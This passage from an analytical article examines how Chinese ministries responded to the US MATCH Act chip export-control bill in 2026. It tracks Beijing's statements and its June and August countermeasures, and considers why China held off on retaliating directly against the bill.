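Chinese officials often criticised American technology policy during these months, but only some of their remarks were about the MATCH Act.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | American step in question | Promise to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Commerce Ministry | MATCH Act and related bills | "Necessary measures" |
| 13 May | Foreign ministry | MATCH Act | None reported |
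| 4 June | Commerce Ministry | US Commerce Department's move against "regulatory loopholes" | None |
| Mid-July | Embassy in Washington | Adding the MATCH Act and two other bills to the NDAA | None reported |
| 5 August | Commerce Ministry | Telecoms and forced labour measures | More countermeasures if Washington adds restrictions |
| Mid-November | Foreign ministry | Rule on remote access to chips | "Do what is necessary" |
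| 25 November | Foreign minister, with his Dutch counterpart | Export controls and chips in general | None reported |

The foreign ministry criticised the bill in May, on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing to meet Xi. The Next Web suggested that Beijing wanted to use the summit to warn of consequences if the bill passed, and to leave the form of retaliation for later. The timing suggests that Beijing wanted Trump to hear the complaint. But the phrases in The Next Web's report are accusations that the spokesperson Lin Jian had made repeatedly, and none of them mentions consequences. The Next Web also doubted that anything said at the summit would slow Congress.

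On 4 June, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" and end discrimination against China, but did not promise any measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). She was answering a question about the US Commerce Department, but her remarks could be mistaken for a response to the bill because the House Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill the same day.

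In July the embassy did respond to the bill's progress. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic American bill but rejected "inserting negative content about China" into it (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu said that arbitrary damage to supply chains served nobody's interest and would "receive no support". This sounds more like an appeal to companies and allied governments than a threat to Congress.

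Chinese officials used stronger language in November about an American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights and interests, according to People's Daily Online. The Commerce Ministry spoke of countermeasures if Washington persisted. Washington had already issued this rule, whereas the MATCH Act was still a bill.

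A week or so later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, according to *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (The Hague Insider, 2026). Berendsen told reporters that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage. In a joint declaration, the two foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of talks on export controls and promised continued communication on semiconductor cooperation, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). The visit gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to warn the Dutch against adopting the American controls, but the public outcome was an offer of more talks.

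In the table, the only Chinese remarks about the bill that promised action are those of 25 April. Chinese officials became no more specific as the bill got closer to passing, which doesn't fit well with an attempt to frighten Congress. They may have been blunter in private, since Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and the public knows little of what the two leaders said about chips.

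### The June listings

On 22 June the Commerce Ministry added ten American organisations to its export control list, subjecting them to the same restrictions as the seven European organisations it had listed in April. They include makers of radar, underwater robots and military drones, suppliers of power units and aerospace parts, and a rare earth business.

The Finance Ministry acted on the same day, telling Chinese government bodies not to buy products made by 46 American companies. It exempted American-owned companies operating in China, according to *中国两箭齐发反制美国* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency China News Service.

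These measures came less than three weeks after the House committee approved the defence bill, but a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the ministry's listings were a response to Washington's expansion of its list of "Chinese military companies". That list had grown from 134 names to 188 and covered more of the solar power, robotics and semiconductor industries. Being on it limits the American military's direct purchases from a company and, from 2027, its purchases through third parties, but does not bring immediate sanctions.

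China's response also used government purchasing and aimed its export restrictions largely at military suppliers. Its two lists contain 56 names if none appears on both, while the American list grew by 54. The similar size may be a coincidence, but China News Service described the response as reciprocal.

Officials would also have had little reason to hide a connection with the MATCH Act, because retaliation can put pressure on Congress only if Congress knows what it is for.

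### The August retaliation

China's measures of 5 August responded to actions by two American agencies. Since the trade truce, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed restrictions on Chinese goods and services including drones, consumer routers, testing laboratories and undersea cables, and had recently added advanced robots and power inverters. On 31 July, the day after a video call between the two countries' trade negotiators, the Department of Homeland Security put more than 40 Chinese organisations on its forced labour blacklist, and the Commerce Ministry complained specifically about the timing.

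China again copied the form of the American measures:

- It tightened controls on exports of drones, drone parts and drone technology to the United States.
- It stopped using American certification companies for follow-up factory inspections, and put an American testing company on its countermeasures list.
- It put six other American organisations on that list, including Applied DNA Sciences, which has technology for tracing cotton. This looks like an answer to the forced labour blacklist.
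- It opened the national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.

The FCC dispute is probably the best evidence of how seriously to take the ministry's standard phrases. Within a week of its MATCH Act statement, the ministry issued a nearly identical conditional warning about FCC proposals, and about three months later it retaliated. By then Washington had added several more restrictions, so China was responding to those as well as to the proposals. Still, the dispute shows that the ministry can issue a stock warning and later act.

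The ministry described its August measures as restrained on the whole and said China valued the hard-won stability of economic relations. It also warned that China would "take further countermeasures" if Washington insisted on new restrictions, as reported in English in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The MATCH Act would clearly be one. This warning is firmer than the April pledge because the ministry used the word "countermeasures", which it had avoided in April, and made clear what would trigger them.

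China would find it harder to copy the MATCH Act than the FCC's rules. American factories do not depend on Chinese lithography machines or the engineers who maintain them, so Beijing would have to respond another way, most likely by restricting materials that American manufacturers need.

### Possible preparations

The Commerce Ministry also issued its procedure for supply chain investigations on 22 June. The procedure attracted less attention than the listings but could matter more to ASML. It might be part of China's preparation for the MATCH Act, but it is at least as likely to be the normal next step after Order 834, which predates the bill.

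Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers could also count as a "necessary measure". But it began before April, so it is weak evidence that China has acted on its pledge.

In November, as the bill was moving towards the final defence package, China extended its suspensions of the October 2025 rare earth controls and the metals ban. It could easily have retaliated against Washington by letting either suspension lapse, but chose not to. Both extensions were short, but that probably had little to do with the bill, because the tariff truce was also extended only briefly.

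### Why Beijing has held back

#### The bill is not law

The simplest explanation is that China does not usually retaliate against bills. In its disputes over chips and minerals since 2023, it has responded to rules, tariffs and orders that governments had already announced. Even its threat over the EU's draft cybersecurity law applied only if the EU enacted the law.

China has also retaliated over an American defence act before. President Biden signed the act for 2025 on 23 December 2024. Four days later China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on seven companies, citing the act's "negative" provisions on China as well as American arms for Taiwan. The embassy used much the same language in July 2026 when it complained about "negative content".

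This precedent supports reading the April pledge as a warning of retaliation after enactment, but it also suggests the retaliation could be mostly symbolic. The seven companies were largely defence suppliers, which probably had little business in China to lose. China might have imposed the sanctions over the Taiwan arms sales even without the act, so it is uncertain how much the act influenced the decision.

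The MATCH Act would damage Chinese industry far more than most provisions in a defence bill would, and a symbolic response might look weak at home. China could still start with a symbolic one, then wait to see how strictly Washington enforced the controls.

#### The truce is worth keeping

China has benefited from the truce, and the ministry's remarks in August suggest that Beijing wants to preserve those gains. But China still retaliated in June and August, so the truce better explains why its measures have been limited than why none has targeted the bill.

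The division between Congress and the White House gave Beijing another reason to wait. ChinaTalk describes Congress as trying to take the lead on export controls while the administration holds back. Punishing the United States over the bill in September would have created a new dispute with a White House that also opposed the bill, and made it harder for Trump to argue that easing controls brings stability.

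#### The allies are making the case

European opposition has given Beijing much of what it could want from a campaign against the bill, and has required almost nothing of Beijing. The Dutch government was already lobbying against the bill in June, and other EU trade ministers backed the Dutch on 30 November. Xinhua reported that Zeiss, ASML's German optics supplier, had warned that the American measures could disrupt global semiconductor supply chains. China's Commerce Ministry gave nearly the same warning in April, but it is more likely to persuade Americans when it comes from a German company.

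The Europeans have also discussed measures of their own. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively", Chen reports. Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, planned to raise the bill with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami.

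Dutch ministers want to present their position as a defence of their right to decide. Chinese threats could undermine this by making it look like fear of Beijing. State media have mostly preferred to report what the Europeans say. Chen's article, for example, quotes Dutch, French and EU officials at length and adds comments from Chinese academics.

Beijing may be overestimating what the Europeans can achieve. Scott approved the three bills only three days after the trade ministers met. The softer servicing rule was already in the House committee's text in April, which suggests it was not a concession to the Dutch. European opposition became much more prominent in November, so it cannot fully explain why China did nothing about the bill over the summer.

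#### Threats may harden Congress

China may be holding back partly because it believes threats would help the bill's sponsors. Members of Congress who want to reduce dependence on China could cite a threat to withhold rare earths as proof that they are right, and could argue that Beijing would threaten to retaliate only if the controls worked. Legislators with doubts about the bill might then support it to avoid appearing to give in.

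This is plausible but hard to prove. Chinese officials very harshly criticized the House's TikTok bill after it passed in March 2024, and Congress still enacted a version the following month. But the House had already approved the bill by a large majority, so the criticism may have made no difference. The MATCH Act also gained support after the April pledge, but other lawmakers and campaign groups were pressing for it throughout, and nothing suggests that the ministry's four sentences changed any votes.

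China's pressure worked in 2025 against rules that a government could quickly suspend. Congress is harder to sway because hundreds of members would have to agree to change course, and the MATCH Act has sponsors from both parties. China would probably do better to pressure the president, who could ask congressional leaders to drop the bill or, if it passed, enforce it leniently.

### When Beijing might act

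If Trump signs the defence bill in December with the MATCH Act in it, China could respond within days, as it did in 2024. It could also wait until American officials draw up their lists of tools and plants, or until the controls reach foreign toolmakers in mid-2027. Waiting would let Beijing see how many machines Washington listed and how many licences it granted.

A response in January could be hard to interpret, because China's two large suspensions expire that month and it might let them lapse over new American tariffs rather than the MATCH Act. The Commerce Ministry would probably make its reason clear, however, since it named the American measures it was answering in both June and August. If the controls took full effect in 2027 and the ministry had still announced no response, the April pledge would look much more like a routine formula.
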